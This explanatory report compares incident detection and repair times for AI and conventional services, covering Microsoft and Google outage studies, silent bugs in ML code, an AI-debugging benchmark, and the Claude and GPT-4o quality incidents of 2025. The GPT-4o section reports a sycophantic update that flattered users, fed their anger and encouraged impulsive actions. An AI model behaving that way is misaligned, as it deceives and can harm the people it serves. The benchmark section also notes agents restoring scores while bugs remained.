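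Monitors missed nearly three times as large a share of the AI incidents as of the incidents in other cloud services. This delays the work after detection as well as detection itself, because a customer usually reports a symptom, while a good alarm comes with evidence. One alarm in the study went off when more than 4% of a service's calls had failed over an hour. It listed each type of failure with a count, and one entry showed that an application's secret keys had expired, so the engineer could see the cause at once. Alarms also often link to a troubleshooting guide, and AI incidents with a guide ended sooner.

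The higher share of human reports can explain only part of the gap. If incidents reported by people took twice as long to mitigate as those reported by monitors, in both kinds of service, the average AI incident would be longer by a factor of (0.617 + 0.383 × 2) ÷ (0.863 + 0.137 × 2) ≈ 1.22. Human-reported incidents would have to take about six times as long to produce the whole factor of 1.72. AI incidents also took longer than others both among human-reported incidents and among monitor-reported ones. Sending the problem to the wrong team adds little, since engineers reassigned 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported and 9.3% of those that monitors reported.

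False alarms take engineers' time away from real incidents. The AI services had more false alarms and more missed incidents than other cloud services, which suggests that their monitors were measuring the wrong things. Many of the monitors had been adapted from those for other kinds of service. The study attributes the false alarms to oversensitive monitors, but oversensitivity alone should lead to fewer missed incidents.

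The figures of 25.9 and 74.4 distinct monitors are harder to interpret. Each monitor behind the AI reports raised about four incidents on average, against 1.3 elsewhere, and the researchers take this as a sign that AI services had too little variety in their monitoring. But the comparison group covers many unrelated Microsoft services, each with its own monitors, so it would include more distinct monitors even if every service had equally good coverage.

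The remedies also differed. Engineers ended more than half of the incidents in the other cloud services with an ad hoc fix, an improvised step that stops the symptom, such as blocking one user whose requests are overloading the service. Those fixes were quicker than any type of remedy for AI incidents. The AI services needed about three times as many code and configuration fixes as the other services, and 2.5 times as many infrastructure fixes.

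Finally, the researchers argue that AI incidents are harder to diagnose because one symptom can have many causes. Nonsensical answers, for example, can come from a faulty graphics processor (GPU), a wrong setting, a code defect or a customer's misuse. This is plausible, and in the hand-read incidents each symptom did have several causes. However, symptoms in ordinary services can also have many causes, and without diagnosis times the researchers could not measure how much delay this added.

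### When the service runs but the answer is wrong

In 14.5% of the severe AI incidents, the model ran and the service returned a bad result without an error. The researchers call this invalid inference ("inference" means running a trained model to answer a request), and it fits the definition of a silent failure. Most of these cases, 10.7% of all the severe incidents, were drops in response quality. In the other 3.8%, content filters either let harmful content through or rejected harmless requests.

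The remaining 85.5% were familiar kinds of outage. In 49.8% of all incidents, the service was slow or partly unavailable, and in 35.7%, engineers or customers could not deploy a model or the computing resources it needed. Invalid inference should be the hardest type to detect because monitors that count errors miss it, and users often had to report it.

The researchers describe three ways to detect bad answers automatically. The service can ask the model to judge its own output, train a second model on examples that people have labelled, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. They consider all three resource-intensive and none fully effective. Asking every question five times, for instance, would take roughly five times the computing power.

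The study gives no times by symptom, so it is unknown whether invalid inference also takes longest to fix. If ordinary AI outages had taken 0.65 units, like incidents elsewhere, these silent failures would have had to average 3.9 units, six times as long, to bring the overall AI mean to 1.12. That is possible for a problem that takes days to confirm, but AI incidents were slower with every type of remedy, so ordinary AI outages were probably slower too.

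The 14.5% figure may be too low. Incidents were read by hand only if they had a high severity rating and a detailed description of the cause, and a gradual decline in answer quality is less likely to get either than an outage. In some cases the fault lay outside Microsoft. Its engineers sometimes resolved a complaint about unexpected content by advising the customer to change the prompt, after someone had established that the model was working normally.

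### How much of the gap is immaturity

When the researchers collected their data, 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or in preview, a trial stage before general release. New software tends to have thin monitoring and few troubleshooting guides, so the newness of these services, rather than AI itself, could explain much of the gap. A fairer test would compare new AI services with new services of other types, but the study doesn't separate its times by stage of development.

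Rapid growth makes the problem worse. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, there were almost ten times as many AI incidents as in the GPT-3.5 period. Much of the sample must come from the following 12 months, when teams were adding customers, hardware and models at the same time. The data end in February 2024, which is a long time ago for this kind of service.

The comparison group, the "other" services, may be unusual too. In the Teams study, engineers ended 11.8% of severe incidents with a one-off workaround, compared with 54.7% for the comparison group. They fixed code in 7.9% of incidents, close to the AI services' 7.6% but well above the comparison group's share, which works out at about 2.5%. The comparison group may contain many simple incidents, or the two research teams may have applied their labels differently. If simple incidents are the reason, part of the factor of 1.72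 has nothing to do with AI.

Even so, the gap is consistent enough to reasonably conclude that, up to early 2024, severe incidents in Microsoft's AI services took longer to mitigate than those in other cloud services. But we can't assume the difference would be as large for a mature service in 2026.

### Google's machine-learning pipeline

A much older system gives a better idea of what fails once the early problems are over. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of running machine-learning pipelines, which are chains of programs that keep turning new data into updated models. It examined outages of one of the largest and oldest of these pipelines at Google, and classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and whether it came from the system being distributed, meaning spread over many machines. Most of the outages were not centred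 on machine learning, and more of them had to do with the system being distributed.

Mary McGlohon, another Google engineer, says in the slides for *Demystifying ML in Production* that about 30% of the outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". The two shares should not be added, because one outage could belong to both groups. She says the usual causes are inadequately tested releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems. These would also describe the Cloudflare and Microsoft 365 outages.

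Microsoft's results are compatible with this. The causes of its severe AI incidents were infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customers' use of the service (14.1%) and operators' mistakes (12.7%). Most of these also cause failures in other cloud services. AI services can still take longer to restore, even if they fail mainly for conventional reasons. The Google researchers counted outages but did not report how long engineers took to explain them, so the 30% specific to machine learning could have taken up most of the engineers' time.

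The 30% also comes from one pipeline over one period, and the share could be quite different a few years later. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services* (2025), a later Google study of three years of incidents in very large machine-learning services, found that outages often came in even sharper bursts when counted by type of cause than when all were counted together.

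Underwood has since said, in slides from a 2021 conference talk, *ML Outage Fable*, that the quality of machine-learning models is hard to monitor, so people outside the company are often the first to notice an incident. The announcement for Underwood's *Nothing to Recommend It* (2021) introduces an anonymised real case in which a misbehaving model seriously damaged a company. The cause was unclear, as it is in many outages, but the timeline was unclear too. When nobody knows when a fault began, F is missing as well as C, and engineers cannot look for a change made just before the fault.

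### Outage data from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies cover many more AI services but have no ordinary services for comparison. They also time different things.

| Study | Incidents | Clock | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 542 public reports, 2021 to August 2024 | First notice to "resolved" | Median 0.8 to 1.3 hours, depending on the service |
| Wu | 709 disruptions, January 2025 to October 2026 | Length of the disruption, counting only those of 1 to 24 hours | Mean about 3.6 hours |
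| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe Microsoft incidents, April to June 2025 | Start of the problem to mitigation | Monthly medians of 8, 7 and 6 hours |

For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (2025), Chu, Talluri and colleagues collected status-page reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI. Providers mark each report with stages such as "investigating", "identified" and "resolved". The time from "investigating" to "identified" is the closest public measure of how long it takes to find a cause, and it averaged 0.84 hours, or about 50 minutes.

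That average may be unreliable because only 205 of the 542 reports (38%) have an "identified" stage, and "identified" may mean only that engineers knew which part to repair. Only 6.15% of the reports led to a public postmortem, including two of Anthropic's 141. On average, the postmortems came out four days after the incident ended.

The study includes a detailed timeline of a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024. Users' complaints began to rise about 26 minutes before OpenAI said it was investigating. Its engineers then took 2 hours 43 minutes to identify the problem, 10 minutes to release a fix and 7 minutes to confirm that it had worked. As at Cloudflare, diagnosis took up most of the outage. The public explanation came a week later.

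*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) presents a larger registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers. After removing duplicate reports, Wu counted 3,085 incidents at the 17 companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Wu selected 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between 1 and 24 hours. These total 2,586.5 hours, a mean of 3.6 hours each. The selection leaves out the many short incidents and the few very long ones, so this mean is not a benchmark for AI outages in general.

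Users do seem to be reporting more trouble. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites Ookla's analysis of complaints on its website Downdetector. Days with major disruption across four AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. A day qualified if an app received more than 10 times its usual number of complaints, so an app that gains users quickly will pass that limit more often, even if it is no less reliable than before.

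The best recent data from inside a company also come from Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents on a platform that runs language models and other AI models for customers. Monitors caught 74% of them before any customer complained, compared with 61.7% of AI incidents in the older study and 86.3% of incidents in other services. The improvement is consistent with immaturity explaining part of the earlier gap, but the two studies covered different services and levels of severity.

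Based on the shares in the researchers' chart, monitors missed 37% of the incidents that needed a hotfix (an urgent change to code or configuration) or extra computing capacity, compared with 20% of the rest.

*An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, a 2026 workshop paper by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues on the same incidents, gives the monthly medians in the table. The 75th percentile of mitigation time was 32 hours in April, 49 in May and 12 in June. The paper's summary describes mitigation times of "up to 49 hours", but a quarter of the incidents in May took longer than that. There were only about 50 incidents a month, so the fall in June may be due to chance.

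These times are much longer than those on the public status pages, for reasons that may have little to do with diagnosis. Microsoft measures from the start of the problem, not from a public notice. The sample contains only severe incidents, though 27 of them could wait for business hours. In 48% of cases nobody changed anything, because the problem was temporary or the system repaired itself, but a person still had to check that it was over.

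Ranganathan and colleagues define diagnosis time separately, as the time from detection until engineers understand the problem, but publish only mitigation times. The causes they found were mostly conventional. The software that runs the models failed in 60% of incidents, usually through timeouts or a lack of resources. In one recurring fault, the customer-facing part of the system timed out long requests while the model was still processing them. Engineers kept the connection open by sending the answer in pieces, and for one customer the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.01% in May.

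All 156 incidents in the study appear under an HTTP error code, the number a server returns when a request fails. Even the bad output it describes, malformed data from a speech model, was noticed because it made another program fail. The sample therefore seems to contain no case in which a model kept responding normally while its answers got worse. In the older Microsoft study, declining response quality made up 10.7% of severe incidents. At that rate, there would be about 17 among the 156. It is more likely that such failures went unnoticed or never received a high severity rating than that the platform had none in three months.

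## Bugs in machine-learning code that raise no error

Some AI model failures have no discrete bug behind them, but many come from an ordinary mistake in the code that trains or runs the model, which engineers can look for as they did at Cloudflare. Fixing times from open-source projects do not show that these bugs take longer to find than bugs in other software, even though a program with such a mistake often runs to the end and produces a worse model. Those times start only when somebody reports the bug, however.

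### Fixing times in 40 open-source projects

In *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) directly compared machine-learning bugs with other bugs. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, for projects that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three popular machine-learning toolkits. They narrowed almost 448,000 projects to 40 and read a sample of 386 bug reports and fixes by hand. The sample contained 109 machine-learning bugs, 119 other bugs and 158 entries that were not real bugs. They counted a bug as a machine-learning bug if it affected the part of the program that relies on a model, even if the mistake itself was elsewhere.

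They measured fixing time from when a report was opened to when it was closed. This period starts at D at the earliest and ends after the repair, so it includes the time to cause but does not measure it separately.

The table converts the published effect sizes into percentages. Each percentage is the share of all possible pairs of one machine-learning bug and one other bug in which the machine-learning bug had the higher value, with ties counted as half. A result of 50% means no difference. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

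| Measure | Pairs in which the machine-learning bug was higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening to closing | 53% | 0.423 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) in the fix | 67% | below 0.001 |
| People involved in the fix | 64% | below 0.001 |
| Lines of code changed | 58% | 0.033 |
| Files changed | 57% | 0.080 |
| People discussing the report | 50% | 0.904 |

The difference in time could easily be due to chance. But with so few bugs, the true figure could be between roughly 45% and 61%, so machine-learning bugs could still be somewhat slower to fix.

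The extra commits and people may mean that these bugs are harder or that the projects were more careful. Developers merged 13.7% of the fixes for machine-learning bugs without review, compared with 37.8% of the fixes for other bugs. A reviewer counts as another person and often asks for changes, which adds commits. The number of people discussing the original report is probably a better guide to how hard a bug was to diagnose, and it was the same for both kinds of bug.

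The time a report stays open is an imperfect measure of the work it took, because a report can stay open for weeks while nobody works on it. Morovati and colleagues also suggest that the projects may have given machine-learning bugs priority, which would hide any extra work those bugs needed. They left out reports that nobody could reproduce and reports that closed without a fix, so the hardest cases are missing, as they were from Microsoft's studies of its own incidents. PyTorch projects supplied 83 of the 109 machine-learning bugs but only 32 of the 119 others, so a difference in how quickly those projects close reports could hide or create a gap between the two groups.

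Of the machine-learning bugs, 52.2% caused a crash and 39.4% made the program do the wrong thing. The second group is closer to what most people have in mind when they call such bugs hard to find, but the comparison of fixing times combines both groups.

### Causes outside the project's code

Jahan, Shah and Rahman (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems*, classed 40% of the bugs they studied in deep-learning software as "extrinsic", almost four times the share in other software. An extrinsic bug comes from outside the project, for example from the hardware, the operating system or a library that other people maintain, so a programmer who starts by checking the project's own recent changes will miss the cause. In one case, a translation model worked on a computer's first graphics processor but failed on its second.

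The 40% also includes changes to what the software was supposed to do, which aren't hidden faults. On the other hand, the researchers linked each bug to a change in the project's code that fixed it, so they may have missed bugs that people fixed by installing a new driver or switching machines.

They also tested four programs that read a bug report and rank the project's files by how likely each is to contain the fault. They used 1,795 bugs from deep-learning software and the same number from other projects. The best program ranked a faulty file first for 47% of the deep-learning bugs and 62% of the others, and in the top ten for 79% and 86%. All four had overall ranking scores 31% to 34% lower on deep-learning software.

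One of the harder reports concerned a model that trained normally on a graphics processor. On a TPU, Google's AI chip, training printed errors but usually continued, and the training loss became NaN ("not a number"). The best of the four programs ranked the right file 38th, and two others ranked it 65th and 93rd.

These results are only indirect evidence about how people find bugs. The programs mostly match words in the bug report with words in the code, while an engineer can move the model to another chip and see whether the fault goes away. The deep-learning bugs also came from 86 projects and the other bugs from only 12, so a few unusual projects could have affected the comparison.

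### Silent bugs in Keras and TensorFlow

Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, define a silent bug as one that makes a program behave wrongly without a crash, a hang or an error message. Engineers diagnosing one therefore lack the starting point that a crash would give them. The researchers reviewed 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, the part of TensorFlow that many programmers use directly, and kept 77 silent bugs that somebody had reproduced and fixed. They then asked developers to rate how hard each type of silent bug is to diagnose, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

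| Type of silent bug | Share of the 77 | Example | Developers who rated diagnosis 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 29.9% | An average that gives a small batch of data the same weight as a full one | 54% |
| Wrong parameter setting | 20.8% | Training that continues after the programmer sets its speed to zero | 56% |
| Wrong displayed message | 19.5% | A progress bar hundreds of thousands of characters long | 36% |
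| Wrong save or reload | 13.0% | Accuracy that drops when the programmer saves a model and loads it again | 54% |
| Wrong shape | 7.8% | A layer that reports the wrong dimensions for its output | 20% |
| Performance degradation | 5.2% | Memory use of 1,508 MB where the previous version needed 176 MB | 55% |
| Wrong structure | 3.9% | A model with a duplicate layer | 42% |

The averaging bug shows how small the visible sign of an error can be. Suppose one batch has two examples with an average error of 10, and the next has one example with an error of 9. The correct average is (10 × 2 + 9) ÷ 3 ≈ 9.67, but Keras reported (10 + 9) ÷ 2 = 9.5, which doesn't look wrong. The bug affected only the reported average and not the training, so it did limited harm, but a programmer comparing two models could have picked the worse one.

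The reloading bug was more serious. In the reported example, a model classified all its data correctly, but after its owner saved and reloaded it, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing between its two categories. Anyone who tested the model only before saving it would have put a useless model into service.

A programmer who sees a bad result usually suspects their own code or data before a toolkit that thousands of other people use. The repairs were also hard to interpret, because Tambon and colleagues could trace only 29 of the 77 bugs to specific fixes, and about half of those 29 needed several kinds of change.

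Of the 103 developers who answered the survey, 72.8% considered silent bugs more of a problem than bugs that crash or hang. The researchers had written to 4,187 addresses and posted on two Reddit forums, so fewer than 3% of those they invited replied, and developers who had lost days to a silent bug may have been more likely to answer. One respondent explained why these bugs last: "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". A model converges when further training stops improving it, which can happen even if its results are mediocre.

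Tambon and colleagues also timed the fixes, using a stricter end point than Morovati and colleagues. They stopped timing when a user or developer confirmed that a fix existed, even if the report stayed open. One user considered a bug solved in June 2020, but the report did not close until August, so timing until the report closed would have added about two months. All 77 bugs were silent, so the times can be used to compare types of silent bug but not to compare silent bugs with crashes.

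Both studies measure fixing time from when somebody files a report. The averaging bug could have given slightly wrong figures for months before that, and none of those months would count. Silent bugs should differ most from crashes in how long they take to detect, which neither study measured. So even if fixing times are equal, the total delay could be much longer for bugs that raise no error.

### Planted bugs and AI debuggers

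Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting the bugs themselves, because they then know what is wrong and where. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, November 2026) planted bugs in 22 machine-learning projects and had AI models debug them. Each project trains a model for a past competition on Kaggle, a site that sets prediction problems and ranks the answers.

The test works as follows:

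1. An AI agent edits a working project to introduce faults. Automatic checks keep a set of edits only if it makes the project crash or clearly lowers its score.
2. The researchers measure the effect of each fault separately, to tell real bugs from harmless edits.
3. A different AI agent gets the damaged project, a description of the competition and the score that the undamaged project reached. It can read and change any file and run any command.
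4. The researchers run the repaired project. It passes only if it regains at least 99% of the original score, still uses the parts that contained the bugs and, in the judgement of another AI model, has a genuine fix for every bug.

Each project has four versions, or tiers, with increasing numbers of bugs, which gives 88 tasks. Fourteen models each had one attempt at every task, so a single task is worth 4.5 percentage points of a model's score within its tier.

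| Bugs in each project | Best result, all bugs fixed | Model with the best result | Share of individual bugs that Claude Opus 5.5 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% (21 of 22) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% |
| 5 | 31.8% (7 of 22) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.7% |
| 10 | 31.8% (7 of 22) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% |
| 23 to 60 | 9.1% (2 of 22) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.9% |

The fall from 95% to 9% is steep partly because a model must fix every bug to pass. An agent that fixes each bug with a probability of 80.9%, independently of the others, will fix all ten in only about 12% of projects (0.809 to the tenth power). Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13.6%. Its performance on individual bugs also fell in the harder tiers, but much less than its pass rate did. An engineer looking for the single cause of an incident is closer to the first row, although engineers on a real project don't know the number of bugs in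 advance.

These are success rates for AI agents, and Wu and colleagues did not time any people. The agents had 40 to 80 turns, each a round of reading output and issuing commands, and at most eight hours per task. The Claude models worked without their extended reasoning mode and might do better with it.

The agents had two advantages over an engineer with a real model. They knew what score a healthy project should reach, which makes it much easier to tell whether anything is still wrong. The projects also ran quickly and gave stable scores, so an agent could test an idea by retraining the model. Cloudflare's engineers confirmed their diagnosis by loading an old file, but the equivalent test for a model that takes weeks to train could take weeks.

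Four of the 14 models were versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that the researchers trained further on planted bugs in other projects. In the projects with ten bugs, the original fixed 15% of them, while the version trained on both easy and hard cases fixed 80.9%, the same share as Claude Opus 5.5. How long a person takes probably also depends a great deal on whether they have seen similar bugs before.

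### Visible and silent bugs

Hardly any of the planted bugs in the first three tiers stopped the program, so almost all of them were silent by Tambon and colleagues' definition. Wu and colleagues instead classify bugs by their effect on two scores. The validation score comes from data that programmers usually set aside to check the model during development. The test score comes from the competition, which grades the model on other examples whose answers the programmer cannot see. A visible bug lowers the validation score, while a silent bug lowers only the test score.

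In one example, a mistake in numbering the categories left the validation score at 0.953 but cut the test score to 0.017. This can happen when a program counts categories from 0 and the competition counts from 1. The validation check uses the program's own numbering, so it counts correct predictions as correct. When the competition grades the predictions, each number refers to the neighbouring category, so nearly all of them are wrong. An engineer who looked only at the validation score would conclude that the model was working well.

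The researchers examined ten models' repairs bug by bug, and all ten fixed a smaller share of silent bugs than of visible ones. Most of the models did worst on bugs in the last stage, where a program formats and writes its predictions. Claude Sonnet 5 fixed 19% of these bugs. The small model fixed 4% before its extra training and 83% after.

In a project that detects insults in online comments, the only bug added random noise to the predictions just before the program saved them. Before its extra training, the small model ran the project, got a validation score of 0.804 where it expected 0.809, and took this small gap to be the problem. It spent 43 turns adjusting settings and never opened the file that contained the bug. After the training, it checked how the program wrote its predictions, removed the noise by the sixth turn and finished in 12 turns.

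A program's test score can recover while bugs remain. In the tier with ten bugs, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the test score in 64% of the projects but fixed every bug in only 14%. When it restored the score without fixing every bug, it had made up for the remaining faults by improving other parts of the program. A company might reasonably call such an incident mitigated, but its engineers would be wrong to think they had found every cause. If someone later undid one of the improvements, the old fault would show up again and look like a new one.

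An AI model rated how plausible each planted bug was as a competent engineer's mistake, and a human expert who checked 30 of them judged 27 plausible. Every model the researchers examined did worst on the most realistic bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of those, compared with 27% to 28% of the less realistic ones. In one realistic bug, the program switched the model into training mode only once, at the start, instead of before each of the 45 passes through the data, so part of the model stayed frozen for 44 of them. Since engineers' own mistakes are more like this one than like deliberate sabotage, the average results probably make real debugging look easier than it is.

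Wu and colleagues could see the damage from a silent bug because their grader had the correct answers. A company that runs a live model doesn't have correct answers to most of what its users ask, so it often has to rely on user complaints to notice problems, as Microsoft did with its generative AI services.

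## Two chatbots that got worse, Claude in August 2025 and GPT-4o in April 2025

In 2025, users of Claude and ChatGPT complained that the answers had got worse. Both services kept running normally, and each developer later published its own account of what had happened. Anthropic traced Claude's poor answers to three ordinary bugs in the systems that run its models. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery of users to an update that combined several training changes to the model, then the default in ChatGPT, and it has not shown publicly which of them was responsible.

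### Three bugs in the systems that run Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to infrastructure bugs alone. Their effects varied across Anthropic's model sizes, which are called Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

| Bug | What went wrong | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Fix released on 4 September; fully in place between 16 and 18 September |
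| Corrupted output | A wrong setting made out-of-place words likely, such as Thai in an English answer | 25 August | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1; 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Word selection | A fault in Google's compiler sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads traffic across its servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so one person could get bad answers for a whole conversation while most people noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

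Anthropic seems to have stopped the second bug, the corruption bug, on some models before understanding it. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a status notice about 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1, which ended when Anthropic rolled back new software for running the model. The dates match those of the corruption bug. If it was the same fault, Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text for five days after the Opus models recovered.

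The third bug was the hardest to diagnose. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one at random from the most likely candidates. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that on Google's TPU chips the most likely token was sometimes missing from these candidates, and they added a workaround. They later found that two parts of the calculation were using different numerical precision. On 26 August they released a rewrite that corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate search for the most likely tokens.

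That search returned completely wrong results only for certain models and request batch sizes. Its behaviour also depended on which unrelated operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually reduced the fault to a short program that failed on a TPU but worked on an ordinary processor, which is very strong evidence for the cause. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled the change back there as a precaution.

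Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic listed two bugs on 9 September in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), and announced there three days later that it had identified the root causes.

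### The update that made GPT-4o a flatterer

Developers train a chatbot partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several candidate improvements, including changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

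The combined model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and praised them when it should not have. It also reinforced people's doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and got a reply that the idea had potential.

Expert testers told OpenAI before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

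### Both incidents on the clock

| Moment | Claude | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| F | 5 August for the first bug | 24 April |
| D | Early August (users complain) or late August (Anthropic investigates) | 27 April, at the latest |
| M | 2 to 18 September, depending on the bug and the platform | 27 April in part; 29 April for the rollback |
| C | 12 September, at the latest | Open; an "early assessment" on 2 May |
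| S | 17 September, in part | Open |

The intervals are:

- Time to detect: about three weeks for Claude's routing bug, if the clock stops when Anthropic began to investigate, and three days for GPT-4o.
- Time to mitigate, from the start of the fault: 30 days to the first release of the routing fix, and five days to the end of the GPT-4o rollback.
- Time to cause: about two weeks for Claude, counted from the start of the investigation. For GPT-4o there is no figure, only five days to a provisional explanation.

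OpenAI noticed and ended its problem much sooner than Anthropic did, but explained it less fully. It probably noticed sooner because its update reached every user of the default model at once, while Anthropic's routing bug at first affected less than 1% of requests.

Neither company fully established the scope of its incident. Anthropic published the shares of traffic affected by the routing bug but not by the other two bugs, and could say only that the third might have affected some Sonnet 4 requests. Everyone who used GPT-4o during those days received the flattering version, but it is unclear which of them got harmful advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) asks whether OpenAI told those people, and how.

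### No error and no exact standard

Like silent bugs in machine-learning code, neither failure produced an error in the logs. But once Anthropic's engineers suspected a particular cause, they could test for it exactly, because each of the three bugs broke a rule that a program can check. For example, short requests should go to short-text servers, and a search for the most likely token should return that token.

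OpenAI's published guidelines tell its models not to be sycophantic, but a program cannot test for that directly. Whether praise or agreement is sycophantic depends on whether the work is good or the user is right. To measure sycophancy, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) had to sort users' claims into seven kinds, including valid, unsupported, contested and unverifiable, and models' responses into another seven, from a strong challenge to explicit approval. Another team could reasonably define those categories differently and get a different rate of sycophancy from the same answers.

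The measurements available to OpenAI made the flattering version of GPT-4o look like a success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day. A crash, by contrast, lowers the numbers that engineers watch.

### How many answers it takes to see a change

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer proves little and engineers have to compare rates. Suppose the old version gives a bad answer 1.0% of the time and the new one 1.5%. Engineers grade n answers from each, and they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The standard formula is:

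n = (1.96 + 0.8416)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.8416 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much individual answers vary, and the divisor is the square of the difference the engineers want to detect.

- (1.96 + 0.8416)² ≈ 7.849
- 0.010 × 0.990 + 0.015 × 0.985 = 0.024675
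- (0.015 − 0.010)² = 0.000025
- n ≈ 7.849 × 0.024675 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 7,747

They need about 7,700 graded answers from each version, or roughly 15,500 in all. Smaller changes require far more answers, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.25% takes about 28,000 answers per version.

This also helps explain why Anthropic's tests missed the routing bug for so long. If six in ten misrouted requests led to a bad answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have raised the overall rate of bad answers by about half a percentage point, as in the example. At the peak of 16%, the rate would have risen by almost ten points, which a test could detect with about 90 answers per version, though that figure is rough because the formula is poor for small samples. Six in ten is a guess, and a high one if Claude usually recovered from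 its mistakes.

The calculation assumes every grade is right. If the grader also marks 1% of good answers as bad, the number of answers needed rises to about 14,000 per version, because the false marks add noise to the results for both versions. Real graders of sycophancy make more mistakes than that. The automatic grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the human verdict on about 92% of the examples they checked.

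### Separating four changes

Engineers who detect a rise can tell that the new version is worse, but not which change made it worse. OpenAI named three changes and mentioned others, so this example assumes four. Each change can be included or left out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible versions. One is the old model and one is the released update, so testing every combination would require training 14 more.

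Engineers can reduce the grading by removing one change at a time. This takes five versions, the released one and four that each lack a single change. At 7,700 answers per version, they grade about 39,000 answers. If one change is responsible, the flattery falls only in the version without it.

This method can mislead if the changes overlap. Suppose the new feedback signal and the memory change could each cause the flattery alone. Removing either one leaves the other in place, so all five versions flatter, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that none of the four changes was responsible. The test doesn't include a version missing both changes, which is the only kind that would reveal the mistake. OpenAI's explanation raises a different difficulty. If several changes each weakened the main reward signal a little, removing one might reduce the flattery only slightly, and it takes thousands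 of answers to measure a slight reduction.

Grading the versions is still easier than training them, because each one needs a separate training run and two runs with the same recipe may not produce exactly the same model.

A suspected instruction in a system prompt is much easier to test. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about the programming tool to three changes. One was a line in the system prompt limiting the length of Claude's messages, which the company added on 16 April 2026 after several weeks of testing found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed prompt lines one by one and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the line on 20 April, four days after adding it.

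That line had no defect in the usual sense. One of the other two changes did contain a discrete bug, which deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm it, and the fix came 15 days after its release. So a discrete bug can take longer to find than a badly chosen instruction, and how hard each possible cause is to test may matter more than whether it is a bug. The engineers could test a prompt line by removing it and rerunning the tests, without training anything.

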